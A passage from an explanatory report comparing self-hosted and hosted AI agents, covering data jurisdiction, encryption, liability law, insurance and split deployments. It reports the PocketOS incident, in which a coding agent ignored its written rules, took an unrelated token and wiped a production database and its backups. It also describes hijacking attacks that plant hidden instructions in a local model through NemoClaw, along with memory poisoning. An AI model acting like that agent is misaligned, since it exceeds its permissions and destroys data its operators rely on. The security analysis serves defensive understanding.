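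OpenAI allowed only a small legal and security team to access the stored data. In October 2025 it said it would not give the data to the Times, the court or anyone else "at this time". An order to preserve records doesn't require a company to disclose them, but it keeps them available if a court later orders disclosure. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* shows that the lawsuit was still running in autumn 2026.

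A court can also demand the files on a self-hoster's laptop, but she would normally learn of the demand and could contest it herself. Most ChatGPT users had no part in the New York case and had to rely on OpenAI to object for them.

### Agents run from China

A provider's location affects who can demand the data it holds. Moonshot announced KimiClaw, its hosted version of OpenClaw, on 15 February 2026. *Kimi Claw*, a memo from the American policy institute IAPS, warned that Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law gives the authorities broad powers to obtain data from Chinese companies and their subsidiaries. The memo argued that an agent with access to someone's whole digital life could be a greater national security risk than TikTok, which collects data from a single app.

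At the time, Moonshot's privacy policy named a Singapore company as the provider and did not mention China. IAPS thought the Singapore registration offered little protection, partly because the policy allowed Moonshot to share data with its affiliates. China Money Network's *China’s Moonshot AI Expands to Singapore with New Sales Role Listed* (2026) reports that the Singapore company changed its name to Novascent in June.

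Moonshot AI's *Kimi Privacy Policy* (2026), which took effect in August, was much more explicit. It covers the KimiClaw app, and the provider is a Beijing company that stores personal information in mainland China. Under the policy, the company can process a user's information without her prior consent when it must follow instructions from government authorities.

Since 12 November, however, Moonshot's terms for the service have applied only to users in mainland China and have directed everyone else to kimi.ai, a separate site with its own terms. The August policy may therefore not describe where a London user's data goes, and she would have to check which company and country the kimi.ai terms name.

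IAPS explained what Chinese law permits but cited no case in which the authorities had taken data from KimiClaw. American law also allows some secret demands for data, so a European could reasonably worry about an American provider too. Both concerns are more serious for some users than for others. A journalist who writes about China has more reason to avoid KimiClaw than someone who uses it to plan meals.

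Self-hosting doesn't settle the question of jurisdiction either. In *Deploy OpenClaw in seconds*, Moonshot AI offers to install KimiClaw on the customer's own computer or to connect an existing OpenClaw agent to the service. IAPS wanted the US government to examine the second option closely, because such an agent may have broad access to a personal machine. *What you're actually connecting to when you deploy OpenClaw* (dstreefkerk, 2026) raises the same concern about self-hosters who use models from MiniMax, another Chinese company with a Singapore subsidiary. But legal access depends on who runs the model rather than who trained it, and a user who runs an open-weight Kimi model on her own hardware doesn't have to send Moonshot any prompts.

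### Anthropic's change to Claude subscriptions

Late on 3 April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude subscriptions would no longer cover OpenClaw, starting the next day. Many self-hosters had been running their agents on a flat-rate plan for as little as $20 a month. They could still use Claude but had to pay for each use, through the API or a separate "extra usage" charge. Anthropic planned to extend the rule to all third-party harnesses and offered affected subscribers a one-time credit worth a month's subscription, according to The Decoder.

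Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". He said Anthropic had limited computing capacity and was giving priority to customers who used its own products and API. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) notes that an agent may run around the clock and use far more computing than a person chatting. According to *Anthropic Reverses Third-Party Agent Ban, Introduces Agent SDK Credit Tier*, Cherny also said that outside tools often bypassed Anthropic's cache, which saves computing by reusing work already done on the earlier part of a prompt. An agent resends its whole history at every step, so bypassing the cache uses a lot of extra computing.

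OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers. The Next Web (2026) reported that users' costs could rise to as much as 50 times what they had paid, or $1,000 a month for someone on the $20 plan. In TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026), OpenClaw's side accuses Anthropic of locking out open source. Steinberger works for OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, but users had less than a day to rearrange their agents and could fairly complain about the short notice. Anthropic's explanation is believable, though the change also made its own agents cheaper to use than OpenClaw with the same model.

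In May, Anthropic announced that subscribers would get a separate monthly credit for outside agents. This was also unpopular, and OpenAI used the opportunity to attract Anthropic's heavy users, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). On 15 June, Anthropic paused the change before it took effect. Third-party apps still draw on the ordinary subscription limits, according to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026). Since 7 October, the Max, Ultra and Team plans have also included some API credit.

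Subscribers can therefore use OpenClaw with Claude again, but their access isn't guaranteed. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* lets people sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code with their own subscription. It forbids outside developers from offering a Claude login in their own products or sending requests through subscribers' accounts, and Anthropic may enforce these restrictions without notice. OpenClaw warns that Anthropic can change billing and limits at any time, and recommends an API key for shared work that a business relies on.

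This overnight change of terms, which critics of hosting can cite, affected self-hosters. They depended on a model company just as a hosted customer depends on a provider. But they could keep their memory files, skills and connected accounts and switch OpenClaw to a model from OpenAI, MiniMax or Z.ai, and some considered local models. If a provider withdraws a hosted agent, the customer loses the harness, the sandbox and the stored credentials as well as the model.

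### Moving an agent somewhere else

Switching providers can be difficult even when competitors exist. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions in July 2026 because it didn't have enough computing capacity. Price can also discourage users from leaving. IAPS calculated that Kimi K2.5 cost about an eighth as much as a leading American model, and feared that users who built their work around its skills and connections would find it hard to go back.

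Being able to export memory and settings makes leaving easier. OpenClaw stores its memory as text files, so a self-hoster can copy it to another machine or read it without OpenClaw. Export options vary among hosted services. Moonshot AI gives users a right to copy their data, but the method it describes for conversations is a copy button in the chat window, which would be tedious after a year of daily use.

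An export rarely contains a working agent. The new provider needs new permission to use each connected account, and skills written for one harness may not run in another. The user also has to set up her approval rules again and check that the new model follows them. If an attacker has planted a false memory, she may transfer that too.

After a customer exports her data, the old provider keeps its copy until she deletes it, and sometimes longer. Moonshot keeps registration details and activity logs after a customer closes her account, as Chinese law requires, and OpenAI had to keep deleted chats while the New York order was in force.

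### Encryption with the customer's own key

Encryption can limit what a provider is able to read, depending on who holds the key and when the provider's machines can use it. Perplexity introduced customer-held keys in July 2026 with SPACE, the sandbox system behind Perplexity Computer. Customers supply a key that encrypts the data stored in their sandboxes. If a customer revokes the key, new sandboxes can't read the data. SiliconANGLE says this makes the data "completely secure".

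This is true only of stored data. While an agent is working, its sandbox, which runs on a machine Perplexity controls, has to decrypt the emails and files the agent uses. Perplexity then sends the relevant text to the companies whose models it uses, and revoking the key doesn't erase their copies. SiliconANGLE mentions only new sandboxes, so revocation may not stop a task that is already running.

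SPACE also keeps account credentials outside the sandbox, which hides them from a hijacked agent but not from Perplexity. The company's software supplies each credential when the agent needs it, according to *Perplexity Unveils SPACE, a Secure Sandbox Platform for AI Agents*.

A customer-held key therefore protects saved sandboxes from a thief who copies them without the key. Once the customer revokes the key, it should also protect them from Perplexity's staff and from a court order for Perplexity to hand them over, provided that no readable copy or usable key remains. Google also offers customer-managed keys for its agent sandboxes, but Google Cloud's *Sandboxes overview* specifies that they protect data "at rest", and Google's own service manages the keys. Google's systems can use such a key until the customer disables it.

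*Applied Social Media Lab Launches Encrypted Spaces* (Berkman Klein Center, 2026) describes a stricter system, built by Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab, that lets people store and synchronise data through servers they don't trust without revealing the data to those servers. An agent on a user's laptop could keep its memory in this system and share it with her other devices. A hosted agent would need the key to use that memory, and the provider could then technically read it too.

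### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to protect data while a program is using it. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the cloud company can't normally obtain. Before sending any data, the customer's software requests a signed record of the loaded program from the processor and checks that the program is the right one, a step called remote attestation. If someone at the cloud company then copies the memory, they should get only encrypted data.

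Confidential computing protects the agent's data from the host, whereas an ordinary sandbox such as Perplexity's protects the host machine from the agent's code. Confidential computing would answer much of the objection that a provider can read everything, and it would also leave the provider with less readable data to give a court.

However, the agent program can still read all the data. A provider that wrote the program could have included code that sends the data elsewhere, so attestation is of little use unless someone independent can inspect the program and confirm that it is the one running. The protection also does not stop a hijacked agent from forwarding private messages.

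The customer also has to trust the company that made the processor. Researchers have repeatedly broken this kind of protection, sometimes with physical access to the machine, which a cloud provider has. The protection also ends when the agent sends a prompt to a model on an ordinary server. To hide her emails from the model company too, the user would need a model that runs on protected hardware or on her own machine.

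## Who pays when an agent causes harm?

Contracts and laws determine who compensates the victim, even when someone else controlled the software and could have prevented the harm. A provider that neglects a clear duty to patch an agent can still owe its customer very little money. A consultant whose hosted agent leaks a client's files will usually have to answer to the client, even if only the provider could have fixed the vulnerability.

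### Who could have avoided the harm most cheaply?

In 1970 the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, because that person will then take any precaution that costs less than the accidents it prevents. Judge Learned Hand had set out a related test in a 1947 opinion, under which people are negligent if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss.

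Suppose an unpatched OpenClaw gateway has a 1% chance of causing a $10,000 loss, an expected cost of $100. Installing the patch takes ten minutes, worth perhaps $5, so a user who knows about the patch and doesn't install it is careless. But if 40,000 users each spend $5, the patch costs them $200,000, and some users will never hear of it. If the maintainers could turn on automatic updates for everyone for $50,000, they could prevent the losses at a lower cost than the users could. With a hosted agent, the provider can clearly prevent them at a lower cost than its users can.

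A bad default is also a reason to hold the maintainers responsible, because they can change it once for everyone. Any convenience lost by changing it should be weighed too.

Responsibility for carelessly granted permissions usually falls on the user who chose them, but others may also have been able to prevent the harm cheaply. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an April accident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. After running into a credential problem, a coding agent took a cloud-account token from an unrelated file and used it to wipe the production database and the backups in about nine seconds. PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules but had left a powerful token where the agent could find it, and the cloud platform didn't ask anyone to confirm the deletion. Removing the token and adding a confirmation step would both have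 been cheap, so Calabresi's principle doesn't single out one party here.

The principle also assumes that the party who can prevent the harm most cheaply can pay damages. A non-profit foundation that gives software away may have little money, and its volunteers might stop writing the software if they had to compensate users.

Negligence law also doesn't compensate victims if everyone involved took reasonable care. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether it is an adequate framework if such care can't eliminate the risk that agents pose to other people. Prompt injection is such a risk, since a malicious email could get through even if the model company, the provider and the user all took reasonable care. The victim would then bear the loss. Under strict liability, the seller pays for harm caused by a defect even if it was careful, and can spread the cost across its customers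 through its prices.

### What the contracts promise

OpenClaw uses the MIT licence, a common open-source licence that provides the software "as is", without warranty, and excludes the authors' liability for any damage. The licence includes no indemnity (a promise to cover someone else's losses or legal costs) and no promise to tell users about a breach. These terms are reasonable for free software, though many users have probably never read them.

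Hosted services accept little liability when an agent causes harm. In 2025, Anthropic's terms for business customers capped damages at the fees the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. OpenAI's terms for ordinary users outside Europe set the limit at twelve months' fees or $100, whichever was greater. Under a twelve-month cap, a customer who pays $200 a month can recover at most $2,400, even if her losses are much larger. Both companies also disclaimed most warranties. Anthropic promised to defend business customers against claims that their use of Claude infringed someone's intellectual property, but that promise doesn't cover an agent leaking a client's files.

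These caps bind only the provider and its customer. The client never agreed to them and can sue under whatever law applies.

The companies behind connected accounts can also refuse to pay. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October that customers who give an agent their banking credentials will bear any resulting losses. This applies whether the agent runs on a laptop or in a provider's cloud.

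### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product and makes manufacturers compensate people for damage caused by defective products, even if the manufacturer wasn't at fault. As corrected in May 2026, it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products.

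Each member state must pass its own law to put the directive into effect. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Germany published its law on 27 October, while Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

OpenClaw and the hosted agents discussed so far were all available before the new rules began. The recitals, or explanatory notes, of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) partly address this by treating a product as newly supplied when an update substantially modifies it. A customer's rights may therefore depend on whether an update changed the agent's purpose or increased its risk. Agents change so often that companies and their customers will probably argue about this in court.

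The EU rules cover software whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. A company counts as a manufacturer if it develops an agent or sells one under its own name, so Asana would probably be the manufacturer of its AI Teammates. Anthropic could be liable too if a defect in its component caused the damage, and the victim could then claim the full amount from either company. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from its importer or authorised representative in the EU.

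The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Non-profit organisations normally qualify, so the OpenClaw foundation probably does, unless it starts charging for the software or collecting users' personal data for other purposes. But a company that builds free software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software. A provider that sells hosted copies of OpenClaw could therefore have to pay for harm caused by a flaw in code it didn't write, while a self-hoster harmed by the same flaw has no manufacturer to sue.

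**Missing updates.** Manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that a defect arose after they sold the product, but not if the defect is a missing security update that was within their control. If the manufacturer supplied the update and the owner didn't install it, the manufacturer may owe less or nothing. An attacker's involvement doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes.

A manufacturer can't make a defective product safe by listing its dangers, because courts have to ask what safety the public is entitled to expect. OpenClaw's maintainers don't count a pure prompt injection as a vulnerability, but a similar statement from a commercial provider wouldn't settle whether its agent was defective. The recitals say that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm. The provider could reply that no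 agent fully resists prompt injection, so the public isn't entitled to expect one to. Both arguments are plausible.

A victim with a plausible claim can ask the court to make the manufacturer disclose relevant evidence, which could include a hosted agent's logs. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

Contracts can't exclude or cap this liability to the victim, so the twelve-month limits above wouldn't apply. But the directive covers only a few kinds of damage, and only when suffered by people, not companies.

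| What a defective agent does | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Deletes a family's only copies of its photographs | Yes |
| Deletes photographs that the family can restore from a free backup | Probably not, because there may be no financial loss |
| Deletes a company's customer database | No |
| Publishes someone's private medical letters | No, though data protection law may apply |
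| Sends someone's savings to a fraudster | No |
| Causes a medically recognised psychological injury | Yes |

The directive doesn't cover leaked secrets or stolen money, which are the most likely losses from a hijacked mailbox. It will help the owner of the photographs much more than the owner of the contracts.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove claims based on a company's fault. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules on 22 October, while centre-right members argued that the EU's AI Act was enough. The AI Act mainly regulates how companies build and use AI, and doesn't give victims a general right to compensation. For now, a company that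 loses money because of someone else's agent must rely on contracts and each country's fault rules.

### Who has to report a flaw or a leak?

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers prevention and reporting rather than compensation. As adopted in 2024, it has required manufacturers since 11 September 2026 to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours, and must also inform affected users. The Act's main security requirements apply from 11 December 2027. After that, a manufacturer's failure to meet them may also help a victim's claim, because under the Product Liability Directive a product is presumed defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the damage in question.

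The Act covers a cloud service if the manufacturer designed it as part of a product that needs the service to work fully. A phone app for an agent whose loop runs on the provider's servers would probably qualify. An agent that customers use only through a website may not, although separate EU cybersecurity rules cover many cloud companies. Organisations that give sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use count as "stewards", which have lighter duties and face no fines under the Act. The OpenClaw foundation looks like a steward, but a company that sells a product based on OpenClaw would have a manufacturer's full duties.

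Data protection law matters more after a leak. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. A consultant who lets an agent work on her clients' files is normally the controller, wherever the agent runs. Her processor is normally the hosted provider or, if she hosts the agent herself, the model company that receives her prompts. If either company uses the data for its own purposes, such as training a model, it becomes a controller for that use. OpenClaw's maintainers are neither controllers nor processors, because they never receive the files. The GDPR doesn't apply to someone who uses an agent only for her own household affairs.

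Under the GDPR, a processor must tell the controller about a personal data breach without undue delay. The controller then has 72 hours to notify the authorities, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending this deadline to 96 hours. If the risk to the people affected is high, the controller must tell them too. A customer using a hosted agent can therefore legally demand prompt notice from the provider, even if the contract is vague.

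### The United States

Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defense to a lawsuit that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law is better known as AB 316. The state Assembly approved the final version 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), although the California Senate Judiciary Committee listed the technology association TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce as opponents.

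California's AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that an AI agent acted by itself, but it doesn't make them automatically liable. The victim still has to prove the claim, and the defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that someone else was partly at fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". If customers of PocketOS had sued it in California, the company couldn't have blamed the agent, but it could have blamed the cloud platform for not asking for confirmation. The same rules apply to a self-hoster, because she "used" the agent and the law doesn't distinguish between companies and private individuals.

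The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has taken a similar position. According to Brinsa, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said on 25 September that he would resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He argued that when companies had claimed a system escaped human control, the records later showed that it had done what someone told it to do. The PocketOS agent is a counterexample because it broke its written rules. Ferguson also suggested that the FTC's powers over companies that fail to disclose data breaches might extend to AI developers.

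These remarks aren't law, and Ferguson has not always wanted to hold developers liable. In 2024 he opposed an FTC case against Rytr, an AI writing service, because he thought a company shouldn't be liable just for offering a tool that customers could misuse. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, adds that consumer protection law covers what a company's agents do, but criminal hacking laws may not always. Those laws generally require intent, which is hard to prove if nobody told the agent to break in. The FTC has since confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers, according to Associated Press' *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026). Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a push by senators from both parties to make the makers and users of advanced models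 liable under civil and criminal law when the models are misused.

Courts have given little guidance on liability for agents. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026), written after models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations during testing, found no clear answer. The closest decisions concern what an AI system said rather than what it did. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a German ruling in June that Google is liable for its AI search summaries. The court didn't accept that users could check the summaries themselves.

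Both decisions make it harder for a company to blame its software. But a court might treat a case involving a hijacked agent differently, because the agent follows a stranger's instructions, whereas Air Canada and Google chose to publish the answers.

### What governments have told organisations

China has gone furthest in restricting self-hosted agents. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reports that in March 2026, government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices. Several had to report existing installations for security checks and possible removal. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) adds that some employees were forbidden to install it on personal phones that used the company's network.

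Parashuraman (2026), in *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*, noted that these details come from unnamed people and that Reuters couldn't immediately verify them. But heise online's *AI bot hype in China* reports that China's national cybersecurity centre published its own warning. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that the industry ministry's vulnerability database issued guidelines and the central bank warned about AI in finance. These measures applied to official and state-owned workplaces and didn't forbid private users from running OpenClaw.

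The *Warning for OpenClaw Users* from ThaiCERT, Thailand's national cyber response team, recommends keeping the control port off the public internet, running the agent in a container and installing add-ons only from trusted sources. It also advises turning off automatic updates for extensions, in case an attacker slips malicious code into one. This doesn't conflict with updating OpenClaw itself promptly, but users could easily confuse the two and turn off both kinds of update.

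A company that ignored an official warning would have trouble convincing a court that it had taken reasonable care, because the warning made the harm easier to foresee. However, a warning doesn't usually create liability by itself.

### Will insurance cover it?

Insurance can compensate a victim when the responsible person can't afford to, but only if the policy covers the loss. A loss caused by an agent may not fit neatly into any one type of policy. Cyber insurance often pays for investigating a leak and notifying people, professional liability insurance for mistakes in work done for a client, and crime insurance for stolen money. An insurer may dispute a claim over a payment that an agent made with valid credentials, since nobody broke into the account in the usual sense.

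Some insurers are also excluding AI from their policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Other insurers have begun to sell cover specifically for AI failures. In Germany, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a press release aimed at insurance brokers, warns that the new product liability law may leave gaps in businesses' existing policies. A small company that sells an agent under its own name may not know that it is liable for harm the agent causes, and its insurance may not cover that liability.

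Self-hosters also risk losing coverage if they misdescribe their security when they apply for insurance. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers sued to cancel a manufacturer's policy, accusing the manufacturer of misdescribing its login security, and the two sides agreed to void the policy. A self-hoster who tells an insurer that she installs patches promptly could face a similar dispute if an attacker gets in through an old, unpatched flaw.

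### A leak through a flaw patched three weeks earlier

Suppose a self-employed financial adviser in Munich lets an agent organise her clients' papers. Attackers exploit a flaw in the agent's gateway and copy one client's tax returns and bank statements. A fix had been available for three weeks. The client, a private individual, loses €20,000 to identity fraud. The attackers are liable, but nobody can find them.

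**If the agent was self-hosted**, the adviser is responsible to the client, because she promised to look after the papers and is the controller under the GDPR. In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a controller has to prove its security was adequate, though a break-in alone doesn't prove it was inadequate. The GDPR sets no deadline for installing patches, but the British government's Cyber Essentials scheme allows 14 days for serious flaws. The scheme doesn't bind a German adviser, but it suggests that three weeks is too long for a flaw that is already public.

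She pays the €20,000 herself unless her insurance covers it. OpenClaw's licence excludes liability, and the maintainers had already supplied the fix. The Product Liability Directive doesn't cover leaks and probably exempts the foundation. If she rented a server, the rental company had no duty to update her agent.

**If the agent was hosted**, the client can still claim from the adviser, because he hired her and she chose the provider. Under the GDPR, she avoids paying only if she proves that she was in no way responsible. Her argument is much stronger than the self-hoster's because she couldn't install the patch, but she would need to show that she chose the provider carefully and gave the agent only the files it needed.

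The client can also claim directly from the provider, which has its own duty under the GDPR to keep the data secure. The provider would struggle to justify leaving a known flaw open for three weeks, especially if OpenClaw had supplied the fix and the provider only had to install it. If both the provider and the adviser are responsible, the client can demand the full €20,000 from either, and whoever pays can recover the other's share.

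If the adviser pays the client and then claims against the provider, the provider may argue that the contract's liability cap applies. If the cap is twelve months' fees at €200 a month, she would recover €2,400 and bear the remaining €17,600, although only the provider could have installed the patch. She would do better if the client claimed from the provider first, because the client never agreed to the cap.

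## Can the work be divided between provider and user?

The adviser in Munich had to either do all the patching herself or depend on a provider that might neglect it. In a split deployment, the provider runs the agent's decision loop and the customer runs the environment where its tools execute. The customer hopes to have professionals maintain the harness while her files stay on machines she controls. Other products divide the work differently.

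### The split version of Claude Managed Agents

In May 2026 Anthropic began letting customers of Claude Managed Agents supply their own sandbox. The agent loop, which chooses each step and recovers from errors, stays on Anthropic's servers. Commands run on the customer's computers or on those of a sandbox provider such as Cloudflare, Daytona, Modal or Vercel. OpenAI had added local execution to its agent toolkit a month earlier, but according to VentureBeat the toolkit doesn't separate the loop from the tools in this way.

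Anthropic announced MCP tunnels at the same time. They connect an agent to tools inside a company's private network, such as a customer database or ticketing system. The company installs a small program that makes a single outgoing connection, which carries all the requests. This way, the company doesn't have to open anything to the public internet, as many OpenClaw users did when they exposed their agents. At launch, the customer-run sandboxes were in public beta, while tunnels were a research preview that customers had to request. VentureBeat suggested that existing customers move to their own sandboxes and test those before trying tunnels.

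### One tool call across the boundary

Suppose a software company uses the split version, and an employee asks the agent why last night's test of the billing code failed. The harness sends her request to Claude, which outputs a tool call to run the test again. Anthropic puts the call in a queue. A program called a worker, on the company's own machine, checks the queue and claims the call with a key that Anthropic issued. The worker runs the test in the sandbox and returns the output to Anthropic. The loop continues there, and Claude might next output a call to read the file that caused the error.

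If Claude also needs a customer's invoice from an internal database, the request goes through the tunnel to the company's MCP server, and the invoice comes back the same way.

The company receives the commands, the accompanying conversation content, a session secret, and a working copy of any attached memory store. Anthropic receives whatever the tools return, here including the test output, the text of the billing file and the invoice. The contents of files the agent opens reach it as tool results, so Anthropic's advertised claim that files and repositories don't leave the customer's perimeter is true only of files the agent never opens. The tunnel's end-to-end encryption protects the invoice in transit, but the model still needs readable text. A company could program its worker to remove sensitive details before returning a result, though the agent might then be unable to do its job.

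A tunnel also can't check whether a request is legitimate. A hijacked agent could request every invoice in the database, and only a limit the company had set on the MCP server would stop it.

### Who is responsible for what

When the work is divided, Anthropic is responsible for protecting the integrity of sessions and the work queue, keeping customers isolated from one another, and limiting what goes into the agent's context, while the customer has more responsibilities than Anthropic does.

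| The customer's duty | What can happen if nobody does it |
|---|---|
| Build and harden the sandbox image, the template for each sandbox | An outdated or malicious program runs in every session |
| Restrict outgoing network access | A hijacked tool sends data to any server |
| Store and replace the worker's key | A thief claims the company's jobs and returns false results |
| Isolate users and sessions from each other | Code from one user's session gets at another's work |
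| Limit the worker's permissions and folders | A hijacked agent reaches files it never needed |
| Keep, edit or delete logs | Private conversations stay on the company's disks |

One of these duties, separating users who don't trust each other, is easy to overlook. A worker's key gives access to its environment's whole queue, so if many users share one environment, untrusted code that obtains the key can affect all of them. Anthropic suggests a separate workspace and environment for each group of people who trust each other, and OpenClaw's maintainers similarly recommend a separate gateway for each group.

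Memory also needs more care than in the fully hosted version. Making a memory store read-only prevents the agent from saving a false memory to Anthropic's copy. But the sandbox has a working copy, and a hijacked agent that can run commands can change that copy and then rely on the false memory for the rest of the session. To prevent this, the customer has to turn off the command tool and give the agent no custom tools that write files. The worker normally deletes the working copy when the session ends, but if the worker crashes, the copy remains, and another session on the same file system may be able to read it.

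Anthropic also lists what it can't do. It can't tell when someone has stolen a key. It doesn't inspect the sandbox image or the worker, so it wouldn't detect a malicious program that a supplier had hidden in either. It can't separate tools from each other inside the sandbox. It can't delete conversations from the customer's machines, so a company that deletes a session at Anthropic may still have a copy in its own logs.

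This list is clearer than much of what other providers publish. It also makes the customer responsible again for most of the work that hosting had removed.

### What happens to central patching

When companies run their own sandboxes, Anthropic can still repair the harness, the queue and the isolation between customers for everyone at once. If it found a flaw like CoreBreak in its harness, those companies would get the repair the same day as everyone else. The session history and saved versions of memory also stay on Anthropic's servers, where malicious code in the sandbox can't rewrite them.

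The company has to patch everything on its own side: the image with its operating system and libraries, the worker, and the tunnel's connector. If a library in the image has a serious flaw, the company has to learn about it, rebuild the image, and replace any sandboxes still running the old one. A self-hoster would have to do the same, and sharing the work with a provider doesn't make this fix any faster.

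A company can pay a sandbox provider to maintain the machines and keep them separate from other customers' machines, but it still chooses the image they run. The choice of provider also affects security. Anthropic's own service starts each session in a fresh sandbox, while Daytona offers long-running sandboxes that keep their state. Keeping state is convenient for a job that lasts for hours, but it can also allow a malicious program to persist. If something goes wrong, the company may have to deal with both Anthropic and the sandbox provider.

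VentureBeat saw the main benefit of the split in how credentials are handled, because a company can enforce access at the edge of its network instead of giving its keys to the agent. The company gets this benefit if it sets up that enforcement, for example with Vercel's firewall. But it also has to look after the worker's key and the secrets for individual sessions, which a fully hosted customer doesn't have to do.

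### A company's agent on the user's own machine

Perplexity sells almost the opposite mix. A few weeks after launching its cloud agent, it announced Personal Computer, software that turns a spare machine such as a Mac mini into an agent with full access to its files and applications. According to OODA Loop's *Perplexity pitches a more secure OpenClaw*, the company says this is safer than OpenClaw because the user must confirm every action and the software keeps an audit trail.

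Unlike people who self-host OpenClaw, users of Personal Computer have a company behind the software. But they give up an advantage of the cloud version. Aravind Srinivas stressed when promoting that version that a mistake can't damage the user's own machine. An attacker who hijacked Personal Computer's agent could reach whatever was on the Mac mini, so the user still needs to keep private files and personal logins off it.

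Confirming every action is a stronger default than OpenClaw's, but a user who has to confirm forty steps to tidy a folder will probably stop reading the prompts. The audit trail would help her afterwards if the hijacked agent can't edit it. An agent with full access to the Mac mini might be able to edit a trail stored only on that machine.

### One gateway for each customer

A hosting company can take over nearly all the technical work of running OpenClaw. It installs each update, keeps the control page off the public internet and makes backups, while the customer chooses the accounts, skills and permissions.

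How well this protects customers from each other depends on whether the company follows OpenClaw's rule of one isolated gateway per customer. A shared gateway labels each conversation with a session key, but according to OpenClaw, the key only directs messages to the right conversation and doesn't prove that someone may read it. Even if the company sandboxes one customer's agent, agents outside a sandbox can still read that agent's conversations by default.

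A hosting company might put many customers on one gateway to save money. If one customer then read another's mail, OpenClaw's maintainers would close a report about it without action, since they don't support gateways shared by strangers. The hosting company would have caused the problem by sharing the gateway, and only the company could fix it.

The company can update all the gateways with the same script, so keeping them separate doesn't have to slow down patching. Genspark gives each user a virtual computer, which appears to follow the rule of separate gateways. Customers of other services should ask whether anyone else uses their gateway, since they can't easily check for themselves.

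Separate gateways don't protect customers from the hosting company. OpenClaw treats anyone who can change a gateway's files as a trusted operator, and the company's administrators can change those files on every gateway they run. An attacker who stole an administrator's login could therefore get into all of them, as with any other hosted service.

### NemoClaw

A user who runs the agent on her own machine can add a vendor's security software. Nvidia released NemoClaw in March 2026 as a safer way to run agents such as OpenClaw, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model* (2026). NemoClaw runs the agent in the OpenShell sandbox and adds network limits and audit trails. Nvidia writes the software, and the user installs and updates it.

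*Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (Itach and Luz, 2026), published in August, describes a flaw in NemoClaw that affected people who ran a local model with Ollama, a popular program for this purpose. If the user visited a malicious web page, an attacker could take control of the model server and plant hidden instructions in the model, which the agent would then receive in every later conversation. Other devices on the same network could also reach the server without a password. The researchers work for Oasis Security, which sells protection for agents' accounts, but Nvidia confirmed the flaw and rated its severity at 8.1 out of 10.

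The flaw came from how the two products were combined. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, so it would not have been open to this attack. A sandboxed agent can't reach Ollama with that setting, so NemoClaw made the server available on every network the computer was connected to. Ollama has a check that blocks requests from malicious web pages, but it skips the check when the server is open in this way. NemoClaw also displayed a message suggesting that the server was reachable only from the user's own machine. For some Windows installations, Ollama itself advised users to open the server so that the sandbox could reach it.

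The people affected had chosen to run a model locally, often to keep their prompts private, and had added a sandbox for extra safety. The sandbox limited what the attacker could do to the rest of the machine, as Itach and Luz acknowledge, but it couldn't protect the accounts the agent had permission to use.

### Has Nvidia fixed the Windows version?

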